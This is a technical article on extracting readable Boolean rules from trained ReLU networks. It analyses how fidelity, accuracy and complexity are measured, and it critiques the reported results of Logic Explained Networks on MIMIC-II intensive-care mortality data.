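# Extracting Boolean rules from trained ReLU neural networks, and how much fidelity the rules lose

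## What is translated, and how the loss is measured

Rule extraction translates a trained neural network into a logical formula over named features, short enough for a person to read. A network for hospital patients computes a prediction from age, diagnoses and laboratory values through a long series of multiplications and additions. The formula that stands in for it might be "death if and only if stroke and high age", a rule that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, extracted from a network trained on intensive-care records. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces the first method to 1988 and describes a wave of papers in the 1990s, a decline, and a revival in recent years as interpretability became a concern again.

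A formula short enough to read will usually differ from the network on some patients, because the network computes weighted sums of numbers while the formula uses only true and false values. How many patients, and which ones, depends on the network, the data and the method. The measured loss also depends on how the differences are counted, and several common ways of counting them are misleading.

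### One linear formula at a time

A feedforward network consists of layers of computing units, with each layer feeding the next. A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, multiplies each number it receives by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a sum s. If it is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), it outputs max(0, s), which is s when s is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is "on" when its output is above zero and "off" when its output is zero. An input's activation pattern is a list with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on for that input and a 0 for each that is off.

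A ReLU unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged, and one that is off outputs zero. The network is nonlinear only because units switch between these states. Among inputs that share an activation pattern, no unit switches, so the outputs of the first layer are linear functions of the input (allowing an added constant). The second layer takes weighted sums of these, which are also linear, and so on up to the output. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) states that, once the on/off states of all earlier units are fixed, the sum entering any later unit is a linear function of the network's input. The inputs sharing a pattern therefore form a convex region bounded by linear inequalities.

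*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example network that has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no bias terms. The first layer's units apply ReLU to x, y and −y, producing u₁, u₂ and u₃. The second layer's units apply ReLU to −u₁ + u₂ − u₃, u₂ and u₃. The network's output is the first of the second layer's outputs, minus the second, plus the third.

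When x = 1 and y = 3, the first layer outputs 1, 3 and 0, the second outputs 2, 3 and 0, and the network outputs 2 − 3 + 0 = −1. The pattern is 110110. Every input with y > x > 0 has this pattern, and the network's output for these inputs is (y − x) − y = −x. When x = 3 and y = 1, the first unit of the second layer receives a sum of −2 and turns off. The pattern becomes 110010, and the output formula becomes −y. The two formulas agree where x = y, so the network's function is continuous along that line but its slope changes there.

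Six hidden units allow 64 on/off lists, but only seven occur in this network, and those seven give just three formulas: 0, −x and −y. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the linear pieces exactly is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is NP-hard. Listing every piece is therefore not a general way to understand larger networks.

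In a yes/no task, the network converts its final sum into a score between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or above usually counts as a yes. The answer for any one patient can therefore be described exactly and fairly simply by a weight for each feature, a constant, and a threshold. This description is still not a rule, because it may have dozens of non-zero weights and holds only for patients with the same activation pattern.

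### From scores to a formula

The methods start from concepts, which are named input features with scores between 0 and 1. Boolean rules use only true and false, so the methods convert each score to 1 (true) if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 (false) otherwise. This conversion is called Booleanization. A literal is a concept or its negation, such as "stroke" or "not stroke". The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

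Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate the rest with a network that has learned to output yes when exactly one of two concepts is true. An input with scores 0.2 and 0.7 becomes (0, 1), and one with scores 0.6 and 0.3 becomes (1, 0). Pairing the Booleanized inputs with the network's Booleanized outputs gives a truth table.

| c₁ | c₂ | Network's output | Minterm for the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | ¬c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ |
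| 0 | 1 | yes | ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ |
| 1 | 1 | no | c₁ ∧ c₂ |

A minterm is an AND of literals, one for each concept in the table, that is true on exactly one row. Joining the minterms of the yes rows with OR gives (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂), which reproduces the table. An OR of ANDs of literals is said to be in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Its ANDs need not be full minterms. Ciravegna and colleagues give the toy formula (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose), which reduces to "nose". Standard algorithms carry out such reductions without changing the formula's answers.

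Other steps lose some fidelity. In practice, the truth table contains only the rows that occur in the available data. If the data had no case with c₁ true and c₂ false, the formula above would shrink to ¬c₁ ∧ c₂, and it would give "no" on the missing row whatever the network does there. Two concepts make only four rows, but ninety yes/no concepts, about as many as the intensive-care data have features, would make more than 10²⁷. Almost every row would then be missing, and the rule's output on new combinations would largely be a default.

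Booleanization adds its own loss when a network's inputs or outputs are not already discrete. In *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* (1997), Craven and Shavlik pointed out that a finite set of if-then rules can describe any network exactly if its inputs and output classes are discrete, because there are only finitely many inputs to cover. Their example is a single output unit with five true/false inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. The output is yes when the sum is above zero. Three rules describe the unit completely: yes if x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, yes if x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅, and yes if x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₅. For the second rule, the sum is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, since x₃ and x₄ can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so the output is always yes when the rule applies.

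The guarantee no longer holds when the same unit receives graded scores. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 0.6, x₅ is 0.4, and the other two are zero. Booleanization makes x₁ and x₂ true and x₅ false, so the middle rule gives yes. The unit's sum is 3.6 + 2.4 − 1.6 − 9 = −4.6, which is a clear no. The rule always matches the unit when every score is 0 or 1, but it is wrong in a good part of the space between those points.

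Booleanizing the concepts sets a minimum on the loss. Suppose ten patients fall in the same row of the truth table and the network's output is yes for seven of them and no for three. A formula over the Booleanized concepts gives the same answer for the whole row, so it must disagree with the network on at least three of the ten. The sum of the smaller counts across all rows is the least disagreement that any formula over those concepts can reach. Dropping concepts to shorten a rule merges rows, which can raise this total but never lower it. Lowering it requires finer concepts (such as two bands for "high age" instead of one) or a better threshold, and finer concepts make the formula longer.

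### What the scores measure

Model accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the true label. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rule and the network give the same answer, right or wrong. Explanation accuracy is how well the rule alone identifies the true label. Researchers normally compute all three on test cases held back from training.

Understanding what a deployed network does requires a rule with high fidelity, while replacing the network with the rule requires high explanation accuracy. A rule can do well on one and poorly on the other, but the difference between the two scores is bounded.

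Let a be the network's accuracy and f the rule's fidelity, both as shares of the same cases. In a yes/no task the rule is right in two situations: the network is right and the rule agrees with it, or the network is wrong and the rule disagrees. Call the share of cases in the former situation p. The share in the latter is then 1 − a − f + p, so the rule's accuracy is 2p + 1 − a − f. The overlap p can be no larger than the smaller of a and f, and no smaller than a + f − 1. Putting in those extremes gives

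a + f − 1 ≤ accuracy of the rule ≤ 1 − |a − f|.

(If a and f add up to less than 1, the lower bound becomes 1 − a − f, but a network and a rule that bad are of little interest.) The gap between the bounds is twice the difference between 100% and the higher of a and f. If the network's accuracy is 80% and the fidelity is 99%, the rule's accuracy must lie between 79% and 81%. If both are 80%, it can lie anywhere from 60% to 100%, so a rule that disagrees with the network on a fifth of cases may be much less accurate than the network or may correct all its errors.

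In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. On a heart-disease data set, the networks were 84.5% accurate and the trees matched them on 94.1% of test cases. The trees' accuracy therefore had to be between 78.6% and 90.4%, and the measured value was 81.8%. The trees were 2.7 points less accurate than the networks but disagreed with them on 5.9% of test cases, so in some of those cases the tree was right and the network wrong.

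The bounds can also reveal that two reported figures are not comparable. Ciravegna and colleagues compare their networks with decision trees, whose fidelity is 100% by construction because the tree is its own rule. At 100% fidelity the two bounds are equal, so explanation accuracy must equal model accuracy. Yet for the trees on a bird-species task, the paper lists a model accuracy of 81.62% and an explanation accuracy of 89.36%, so the two columns must be on different scales. Some papers score the rule by F1, which combines the share of the rule's positive answers that are correct (precision) with the share of actual positives that it finds (recall). An F1 score cannot be used in the inequality above.

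Researchers usually use a rule's complexity as a proxy for its readability. Ciravegna and colleagues rewrite each rule in DNF and count its terms. Craven and Shavlik counted a tree's internal nodes and the symbols in its splits, and they allowed splits such as "at least two of these three conditions". That split counts as three symbols in their measure, but in DNF it becomes three ANDs with six literals between them. Complexity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and they don't measure whether a doctor understands the rule.

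Definitions of consistency, meaning whether repeated runs give the same rule, also differ. Ciravegna and colleagues train on different portions of the data, or from different random starting points, and count how often the same concepts recur in the formulas. El Mekkaoui and colleagues check whether the rules from different training sessions make the same predictions. If nearly every stroke patient in a data set is old, the rules "stroke" and "stroke and high age" for predicting death will agree on almost everyone and pass this second test, though a reader would take them for different claims about who dies. Counting concepts seems the more relevant test for a rule that people are supposed to read.

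### When 80% means nothing

Fidelity, the share of cases on which the rule and the network agree, can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, as in mortality data. Suppose the network predicts death for 20 of 100 patients, and the extracted rule predicts death for 10, 5 of whom are among the network's 20. The two agree on 80 patients, so fidelity is 80%, although the rule misses 15 of the 20 deaths the network predicts.

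| | Rule: death | Rule: survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: death | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Network: survival | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The rule and the network agree on 5 + 75 = 80 of the 100 patients, so fidelity is 80%. A rule that never predicts death would also score 80%, and flagging 10 patients at random would score 74% on average. The extracted rule flags only 5 of the 20 patients the network flagged, and the network predicted survival for half of the patients the rule flagged.

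The single figure hides this because the 80 easy patients outnumber the 20 who matter. When the patients are split by the network's answer, the rule matches the network on 94% of the predicted survivors but only 25% of the predicted deaths. A reported fidelity therefore means little without a separate figure for each class and a baseline, which is the fidelity of always giving the network's most common answer. Without them, a fidelity of 80% could come from a rule that captures a good part of what the network does or from one that captures nothing.

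### Two ways to get a rule

Methods for extracting rules fall into two main families, a division that goes back to *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, run the network on a set of inputs and fit a readable model, called a surrogate, to the resulting input-output pairs. Decompositional methods build rules from the network's weights or hidden units. For example, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so that each unit can be written as a Boolean rule. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 extraction methods, nearly half of which are pedagogical.

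## A formula for each input, joined into one rule: the ReLU version of Logic Explained Networks

Logic Explained Networks (LENs) combine decompositional and pedagogical extraction. Ciravegna and colleagues use a network's weights to decide which concepts matter for a given input, as decompositional methods do, but they write the formula from recorded inputs and outputs, as pedagogical methods do. LENs include several kinds of network that take concept scores between 0 and 1 and return a score for each class. One of them is a nearly ordinary ReLU network. Its training adds only an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes unnecessary weights towards zero. Extraction happens after training and does not change the network.

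### From one input to one AND

An example network has two input concepts, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. One unit outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the other outputs ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the network adds them, which gives |x₁ − x₂|. An output of 0.5 or more counts as a yes.

For the input (0, 1), the two units receive sums of −1 and 1, so only the unit computing ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is on. The extraction algorithm deletes the other unit and multiplies the remaining weights along the path from input to output. This gives the formula x₂ − x₁, which equals the network's output of 1 at (0, 1). The formula holds wherever x₂ is larger than x₁.

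The same calculation works at any depth. For a network with three layers of weights, let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices, with one row per unit, and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the constants. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. For inputs with that activation pattern, the network's final sum is a linear formula with

weights W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and constant b₃ + W₃D₂b₂ + W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁.

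Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, prove the general case by induction on the number of layers, and Ciravegna and colleagues state the reduction as a theorem. Listing all the linear pieces of a large network is infeasible, but a single pass through the network finds the piece that contains a given input, and the translation is exact up to this point.

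The linear formula usually has a non-zero weight on nearly every concept, so the algorithm prunes it. It divides the absolute value of each weight by the largest absolute value and drops every concept whose result is below 0.5. It then writes each remaining concept as a literal, negated if the concept is false for this input. The AND of these literals is the local explanation. At (0, 1) both weights have absolute value 1, so the algorithm keeps both concepts and the local explanation is ¬x₁ ∧ x₂.

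PyPI's *Deep logic*, the documentation page for an early version of the software, illustrates the purpose of pruning by adding two dummy concepts to the two-concept problem, one always 0 and the other always 1. Without pruning, every local explanation would contain four literals, two of them meaningless. Pruning shortens the explanation for the input whose first two scores are 0 and 1 to "not f1 and f2".

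These ANDs can look quite sensible on real data. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), one local explanation for a malicious Windows program is that it has a high-entropy section, is not a DLL (a shared code library) and has no debugging information. A security expert recognised this as typical of malware that compresses or encrypts its code to hide it.

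Picchiotti and Gori trained a network whose linear pieces matched the terms of a known formula. They generated 100,000 samples with ten true/false features and labeled them with the rule (v₁ ∧ v₃) ∨ (v₂ ∧ ¬v₃), which depends on only three of the features. A network with hidden layers of four and two units learned the rule perfectly and used just three activation patterns. In the first, every unit was off and the answer was no. The second contained exactly the inputs with v₁ and v₃ true, and its linear formula gave v₂ a weight of zero. The third contained the inputs with v₂ true and v₃ false, and its formula gave v₁ a weight of zero. Pruning would do no harm in such a network, because it removes from each AND only a concept that the term does not need.

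This result depended on how they trained the network. When Picchiotti and Gori removed a penalty on the units' activity, the network still solved the problem but used eight patterns, one for each combination of the three features. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on every input but have different weights for a given input, so their local explanations may differ too. Picchiotti and Gori also warn against treating the weights as measures of importance when the inputs are strongly correlated, as they normally are in medical records.

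### Joining the ANDs

The algorithm collects a local explanation for every available input that the network assigns to the class. It counts how often each AND occurs, discards the rare ones and joins the rest with OR. Of the four inputs made of zeros and ones, the |x₁ − x₂| network assigns (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the class. The rule is again (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂), known as XOR, and it matches the network on all four.

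The Quine–McCluskey algorithm then shortens the formula without reducing its fidelity. It merges pairs of ANDs that differ only in the sign of one literal, such as (a ∧ b) and (a ∧ ¬b), into what they share, here a. It repeats this until no such pair is left, then picks a small set of the remaining ANDs that covers every case. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) describes a software library that offers ReLU networks as one of three architectures and prints rules in DNF.

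Discarding ANDs reduces fidelity, and researchers have tried several ways of choosing which to keep. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) describes the original method, which takes the k most frequent local explanations, with k normally between 3 and 10. It adds them one at a time and keeps an AND only if it makes the formula more accurate on validation data. This greedy procedure can miss the best combination, so Jain and colleagues test every subset instead. That is feasible for ten ANDs, which have 1,024 subsets, but not for a hundred.

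Anthony and colleagues compared ways of joining the ANDs on 25,000 program files, using between 5 and 30 selected features. Rules that included the ANDs without further selection predicted best, but they were far too long to read. The greedy procedure gave short rules with lower fidelity, which they attribute to its ranking of ANDs by individual accuracy. That ranking favours broad conditions that catch many malicious files but also flag many harmless ones. Their alternative first keeps only ANDs at least as precise as the network, then moves that cut-off up and down for as long as the rule's accuracy improves. The resulting rules were about as short as the greedy ones and matched the network better at every number of features they tried.

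All of these procedures choose ANDs by accuracy. In the example code on the *Deep logic* page, the function that joins the local explanations takes the true labels as an argument. If the network makes a systematic mistake, an AND that correctly describes the mistake will lower the formula's accuracy, so the procedure will tend to leave it out. The final rule can then be more accurate than the network while omitting the network's mistakes. Someone auditing the network would want the ANDs chosen by fidelity.

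### What rounding the scores costs

The XOR rule matches |x₁ − x₂| on the four corner inputs. But booleanization turns the input (0.45, 0.55) into (0, 1), so the rule gives yes, while the network's output is 0.10, a clear no.

The error comes from putting (0.45, 0.55) in the same row of the truth table as inputs like (0.1, 0.9), where the network outputs 0.8. If the network classifies any input in that row as positive, the method produces the minterm ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, which covers the whole row. The linear reduction is correct for (0.45, 0.55), since −0.45 + 0.55 is exactly 0.10.

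If the inputs are spread evenly over all pairs of scores between 0 and 1, the rule outputs yes for half of them and the network for a quarter. The rule outputs yes wherever the network does, so the two disagree on a quarter of inputs and fidelity is 75%. A rule that always output no would also score 75%. In each of the two rows where the rule outputs yes, the network outputs yes for exactly half the inputs, so no other formula over these two concepts can do better.

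Finer concepts reduce the loss, but slowly. If each score is cut into n equal bands, with n even (n = 2 is the usual cut at 0.5), the best formula disagrees with the network on 1/(2n) of inputs and needs n ANDs. With four bands, the loss is 12.5% and the formula has four ANDs, one of which is "x₁ below 0.25 and x₂ at least 0.5". Reducing the loss to 1% takes 50 bands and 50 ANDs, because the boundary between the network's yes and no regions is a diagonal line, which a Boolean rule can only approximate with a staircase. *ERIC* (2020), which extracts rules from image-recognition networks, attributes the common trade-off between explainability and fidelity to this kind of information loss.

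Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024) show the same effect in trained networks in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*. They generated data with five features spread evenly between 0 and 1 and labelled a case positive if x₁ > 0.5 and either x₂ > 0.2 or x₃ > 0.7. Over 15 runs, ReLU networks averaged 99.12% accuracy. The rules extracted from them were 93.12% accurate, and the rule from the best run was just x₁ > 0.5.

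The 0.5 cut-off, rather than pruning, appears to explain why x₂ and x₃ disappear. Among cases with x₁ above 0.5, the only negatives are those with x₂ at most 0.2 and x₃ at most 0.7, which make up 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of these cases. Cutting x₂ and x₃ at 0.5 divides the cases into four groups, and positives are the majority in all four (60% in the group where both are low). The best formula over concepts cut at 0.5 is therefore x₁ alone, which is wrong on 7% of all cases, so the measured 93.12% is about as high as any rule with those cut-offs could reach. The 0.5 cut-off isn't essential to the method, as Anthony and colleagues note, but users would have to choose or learn a better one for each concept.

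### Small weights that add up

Pruning can cause errors even when every input is exactly 0 or 1. Consider four yes/no concepts and a network whose final sum is

3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5,

with a positive sum counting as yes. (A single hidden unit that computes the first four terms is enough, and its sum is never negative on these inputs.) If x₁ is true, the sum is at least 0.5, so the answer is yes. If x₁ is false, the other three concepts must all be true to bring the sum above zero. The network is therefore exactly x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄), and its answer is yes on 9 of the 16 possible inputs.

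Dividing the weights by the largest gives 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, so pruning keeps only x₁. The eight inputs with x₁ true all have the local explanation "x₁". The ninth input with output yes is 0111, where x₁ is false and the other three concepts are true. Only x₁ is left to describe this input, so its local explanation is "¬x₁". This is close to the opposite of what happened, because the three pruned concepts produced the yes despite the absence of x₁.

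Joining the two explanations gives x₁ ∨ ¬x₁, which is true for every input. It agrees with the network only on the 9 yes inputs, so fidelity is 9/16, or 56%. If the algorithm discards ¬x₁ as rare, the rule becomes x₁, which is wrong only on 0111, and fidelity rises to 15/16, or 94%. The exact rule has four literals, so pruning improved readability very little here.

Pruning does this damage by making each AND cover more combinations of concept values. A full minterm over four concepts covers one row of the truth table, but after pruning removes three of the concepts, it covers eight. The algorithm has checked the network's output on one of these rows and in effect extends it to the other seven. With ninety concepts, of which two remain after pruning, the AND for a single patient covers 2⁸⁸ combinations.

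Discarding the odd explanation does not always fix the rule. Changing the constant from −2.5 to −0.5 turns the network into an OR of the four concepts. The weights are the same, so pruning still leaves only x₁, but the ranking of the two candidate rules reverses.

| Network's sum | Exact rule | Fidelity of "x₁" | Fidelity of "always yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5 | x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) | 15/16 | 9/16 |
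| 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 0.5 | x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄ | 9/16 | 15/16 |

The pruning test uses only the weights, but the constant determines how many small weights it takes to change the answer. The final rule also depends on how common each input is. With the constant at −2.5 again, if 40 of 100 cases have x₁ true, 50 are 0111 and 10 have no concept true, then ¬x₁ becomes the most frequent local explanation. The greedy procedure then ends with the always-true rule, whose fidelity of 90% is only the baseline.

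The same problem can occur with three inputs. AIhub's *TELL* (2025), a plain-language article by Alessio Ragno, uses the sum 5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5, which is positive exactly when x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). The LEN pruning test would give x₂ and x₃ values of 0.4 and drop both. Ragno notes that for a single unit with no negative weights, one can read the rule directly from the weights by finding the minimal sets of weights that add up to more than the threshold, here 2.5. For the four-concept example, this gives {x₁} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, which is the exact rule.

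Jain and colleagues found the misleading negation while explaining the tags on programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. A network using another LEN design, the entropy layer, had learned that the words "C#" and ".NET" both indicate the tag C#. For a question that mentioned .NET but not C#, the extracted explanation was "¬C# ∧ .NET", which wrongly implies that omitting the language's name is evidence for the tag. They fix this by flipping each retained concept and recomputing the prediction. If the flip raises the score for the class, the literal counted against the class, and they remove it.

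They tested the change by explaining a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on three tags. They altered words, starting with those the explanation ranked as most relevant, and tracked the model's prediction. Lower values on this measure mean more faithful explanations. The change reduced the value from 0.50 to 0.05. Two versions of LIME, a widely used method that scores the importance of each word, got 0.39 and 0.44.

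The flip test would catch the bad literal in the four-concept example. Turning x₁ on at 0111 raises the sum from 0.5 to 3.5, so the test would remove ¬x₁. But pruning has already removed x₂, x₃ and x₄, so removing ¬x₁ leaves an AND with no literals. Such an AND is true everywhere, so the algorithm must either discard the case or return to the always-true rule. A better pruning test would check whether the retained concepts fix the answer whatever values the others take. At 0111 they don't, because with x₁ false the sum ranges from −2.5 to 0.5.

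### The μ and ψ networks

The ReLU version keeps every connection and prunes only when writing an explanation, but Ciravegna and colleagues also present two designs that prune the network itself. In a μ network, pruning removes input concepts for the whole network, so every prediction uses the same short list. In a ψ network, pruning acts on each unit, leaving all units with the same small number of incoming connections. These units use a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, instead of ReLU. A unit with three inputs, for example, has a truth table of only eight rows, so the algorithm can write a formula for each unit and substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer.

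Pruning the network instead of the extracted rule can preserve fidelity but reduce the network's accuracy. Suppose the true labels follow x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) and all 16 inputs are equally common. A ReLU network can learn this perfectly, and if extraction prunes its rule to x₁, fidelity is 15/16. A μ network left with only x₁ can do no better than answer x₁. Its rule then has perfect fidelity, but the network is wrong on 1/16 of cases. Both rules are x₁, so their explanation accuracy is the same. The ReLU network is the better classifier, but its user gets a slightly false description of it, while the μ network's user knows that the printed rule is what the network does.

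Ciravegna and colleagues describe this trade-off. In their comparison, the ReLU network keeps its full learning capacity but has "Low" interpretability, because concepts missing from an explanation still contribute to the prediction. The ψ network has the opposite problem. Barbiero and colleagues call its classification performance "still quite limited" and attribute this to the extreme pruning.

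Ragno and colleagues retrained all three designs 15 times on several data sets. They measured fidelity as the F1 score between the rule's answers and the network's, so the figures below are not the percentage of cases where the two agree.

| Task | ReLU | μ | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of countries on principles of democracy | 85.46 | 97.49 | 60.30 |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 93.72 | 99.90 | 69.62 |
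| Bird species, from named visual attributes | 97.45 | 94.80 | 75.35 |
| Bird species, from similarity to 768 learned image parts | 63.77 | 75.58 | 86.17 |

The accuracies of the three designs were within two percentage points of each other on every task, so μ gave better rules with little or no loss of accuracy. Its rules matched the network better than the ReLU version's on every task except the bird task with named attributes, as expected when a network uses only the concepts in its rule. The low ψ figures are more surprising, since ψ networks have the simplest structure. A likely reason is that reading a ψ network as logic rounds every unit's output to 0 or 1, so errors can enter at each layer and not only at the inputs. That doesn't explain why ψ did best on the last task, where the ReLU version did worst. The ReLU version's rules seem to have suffered most there because they depend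 on choosing a few important concepts separately for each image, and that task has 768 graded inputs.

### What "for all" claims

Ciravegna and colleagues print their rules in first-order logic, with a quantifier in front. The XOR rule becomes

∀c ∈ C: y ↔ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂),

or "for every input c in the concept space C, the answer is yes if and only if exactly one of the two concepts is true". The concept space contains every possible combination of scores, while the evidence is a finite list of inputs on which someone ran the network. Ciravegna and colleagues acknowledge that the formula rests on an assumption that it generalises beyond the sample.

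A single counterexample makes a "for all" statement false. The input (0.45, 0.55) refutes the XOR formula, even though the data contained all four rows of its truth table. For 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5, the input 0111 refutes the statement "for every input, yes if and only if x₁". If the data don't include that input, the rule will score 100% fidelity and nothing in the extraction will reveal the error.

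If the rule matches the network on all of 1,000 held-out cases, drawn at random from the same population as future ones, the data do support a weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of cases from that population. A higher rate would have produced at least one mismatch more than 95% of the time. The claim does not cover a hospital with a different mix of patients, where a combination that was rare or absent in the original data may be common.

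## The test on intensive-care mortality: MIMIC-II

Ciravegna and colleagues tested rule extraction on toy problems and on hospital records, where the rules from the ReLU network disagreed with the network on about a quarter of patients. The records come from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care stays at one hospital. The task is to predict whether a patient will die within 28 days of admission to intensive care, using 90 features such as age, diagnoses and first laboratory results.

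They describe their procedure as ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into ten parts and tests on each part once after training on the other nine. The published scores are averages over the ten test sets.

### Which patients

Ciravegna and colleagues describe MIMIC-II as a database of 32,536 patients, but they almost certainly trained on far fewer. Their rules contain unusual feature names such as "sapsi_first". *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) tests another LEN design on the same task, and its rules contain "mal_flg", "iv_day_1" and "hour_icu_intime". All of these names are column headings in a file of 1,776 patients that Raffa (2016), in *Clinical data from the MIMIC-II database for a case study on indwelling arterial catheters*, released for a textbook exercise.

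The number of features also fits Raffa's file, which has 46 columns: nine are outcomes or text, 12 are yes/no flags and 25 are numbers. Barbiero and colleagues turned continuous measurements into categories, each with its own yes/no feature, and Ciravegna and colleagues used five categories for blood pressure. If every other numeric column were split into three bands (low, normal, high), the total would be 89, one short of the 90 that both papers report.

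The accuracy scores also suggest a small sample. Ciravegna and colleagues print ten accuracy figures for MIMIC-II, and each is a whole number of 890ths after rounding (80.11%, for instance, is 713/890). Only about one in eleven percentages with two decimals can be written this way, so the averages seem to rest on about 890 test predictions. These could be 890 patients who remained after Barbiero and colleagues dropped records with missing data, or five test sets of 178, each a tenth of Raffa's file. The 79.05% accuracy of Barbiero and colleagues' own network isn't a whole number of 890ths, so they may have split the patients differently for it.

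Raffa's patients came from a study of arterial catheters, which took only patients on mechanical ventilation who did not need drugs to support their blood pressure. None of them had sepsis. A formula that begins "for every patient" is therefore supported, at best, for patients of this kind at one hospital.

### The scores

The table gives the averages for the three networks of Ciravegna and colleagues, the entropy network of Barbiero and colleagues (which learns during training to ignore most concepts), and two models that consist of rules from the start. Bayesian rule lists collect feature combinations that are common in the data, then pick an ordered list of if-then rules from them.

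| Model | Model accuracy (%) | Explanation score (%) | Fidelity (%) | Complexity (terms) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 80.11 | 70.28 | 75.62 | 39.5 | 53.75 |
| μ network | 80.00 | 71.84 | 88.37 | 15.8 | 71.43 |
| ψ network | 77.19 | 49.51 | 51.63 | 20.6 | 27.62 |
| Entropy network | 79.05 | 66.93 | 79.11 | 3.5 | 28.75 |
| Decision tree | 77.53 | 69.15 | 100 | 66.6 | 40.49 |
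| Bayesian rule list | 76.40 | 70.59 | 100 | 57.7 | 30.48 |

The differences in model accuracy are small. The ReLU network classified one more patient in 890 correctly than the μ network (0.11 points), and 23 more than the tree. Ciravegna and colleagues call the "±" figures beside their scores standard deviations, but Barbiero and colleagues report the same figures for the tree, the rule list and the ψ network as standard errors. Standard errors seem more likely, because chance variation over 890 patients at 80% accuracy gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and the printed values range from 0.95 to 1.87. If so, the ReLU network's lead over the tree is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

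The comparison may also have favoured the neural networks a little. Barbiero and colleagues capped the tree at five levels to keep its rules to a comparable length. They searched for good settings for the entropy network but left the rule lists at their default settings because tuning them would have taken too long.

The μ network was as accurate as the ReLU network, and its rules were less than half as long, agreed with their network far more often, and used the same concepts more consistently from run to run. Keeping every connection in the ReLU network and pruning only when extracting the rules gave no measurable benefit on these patients. The entropy network's rules were by far the shortest, at 3.5 terms, and would be easy for a doctor to read, but the concepts in them changed a lot between training runs.

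### Why 80.11 and 70.28 are not comparable

Explanation scores and model accuracies are on different scales here, as they were for the bird-species trees. A decision tree is its own rule, yet its explanation score is 69.15% and its model accuracy is 77.53%. The ten-point gap between the ReLU network's two scores in the first row therefore doesn't measure the accuracy lost when a rule replaces the network.

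Barbiero and colleagues report the same explanation scores for the tree, the rule list and the ψ network, and define the score as the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 for each class is 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of correct predictions in that class and e is the total number of errors. If the tree correctly predicts 113 deaths and 577 survivals among 890 patients and gets the other 200 wrong, its accuracy is 690/890, or 77.53%. Its F1 is 226/426 = 53% for deaths and 1,154/1,354 = 85% for survivals, which average to 69.1%. This accuracy and average F1 match the published figures almost exactly.

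Average F1 is lower than accuracy here because the models do badly on deaths, the smaller class, and the average gives that class half the weight. From accuracy to average F1, the tree drops 8.4 points and the rule list drops 5.8, although neither involves translating a network into rules. The ReLU network drops 9.8 points. Most of that is probably due to the change of metric, and translation may account for only a few points. The network's own average F1 would settle this, but neither paper reports it.

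Scores within the explanation column can be compared fairly. The rules from the μ network, the rule list, the ReLU network and the tree all score between 69% and 72%, with standard errors of about two percentage points, so they are hard to tell apart as stand-alone predictors of death.

### The missing death rate

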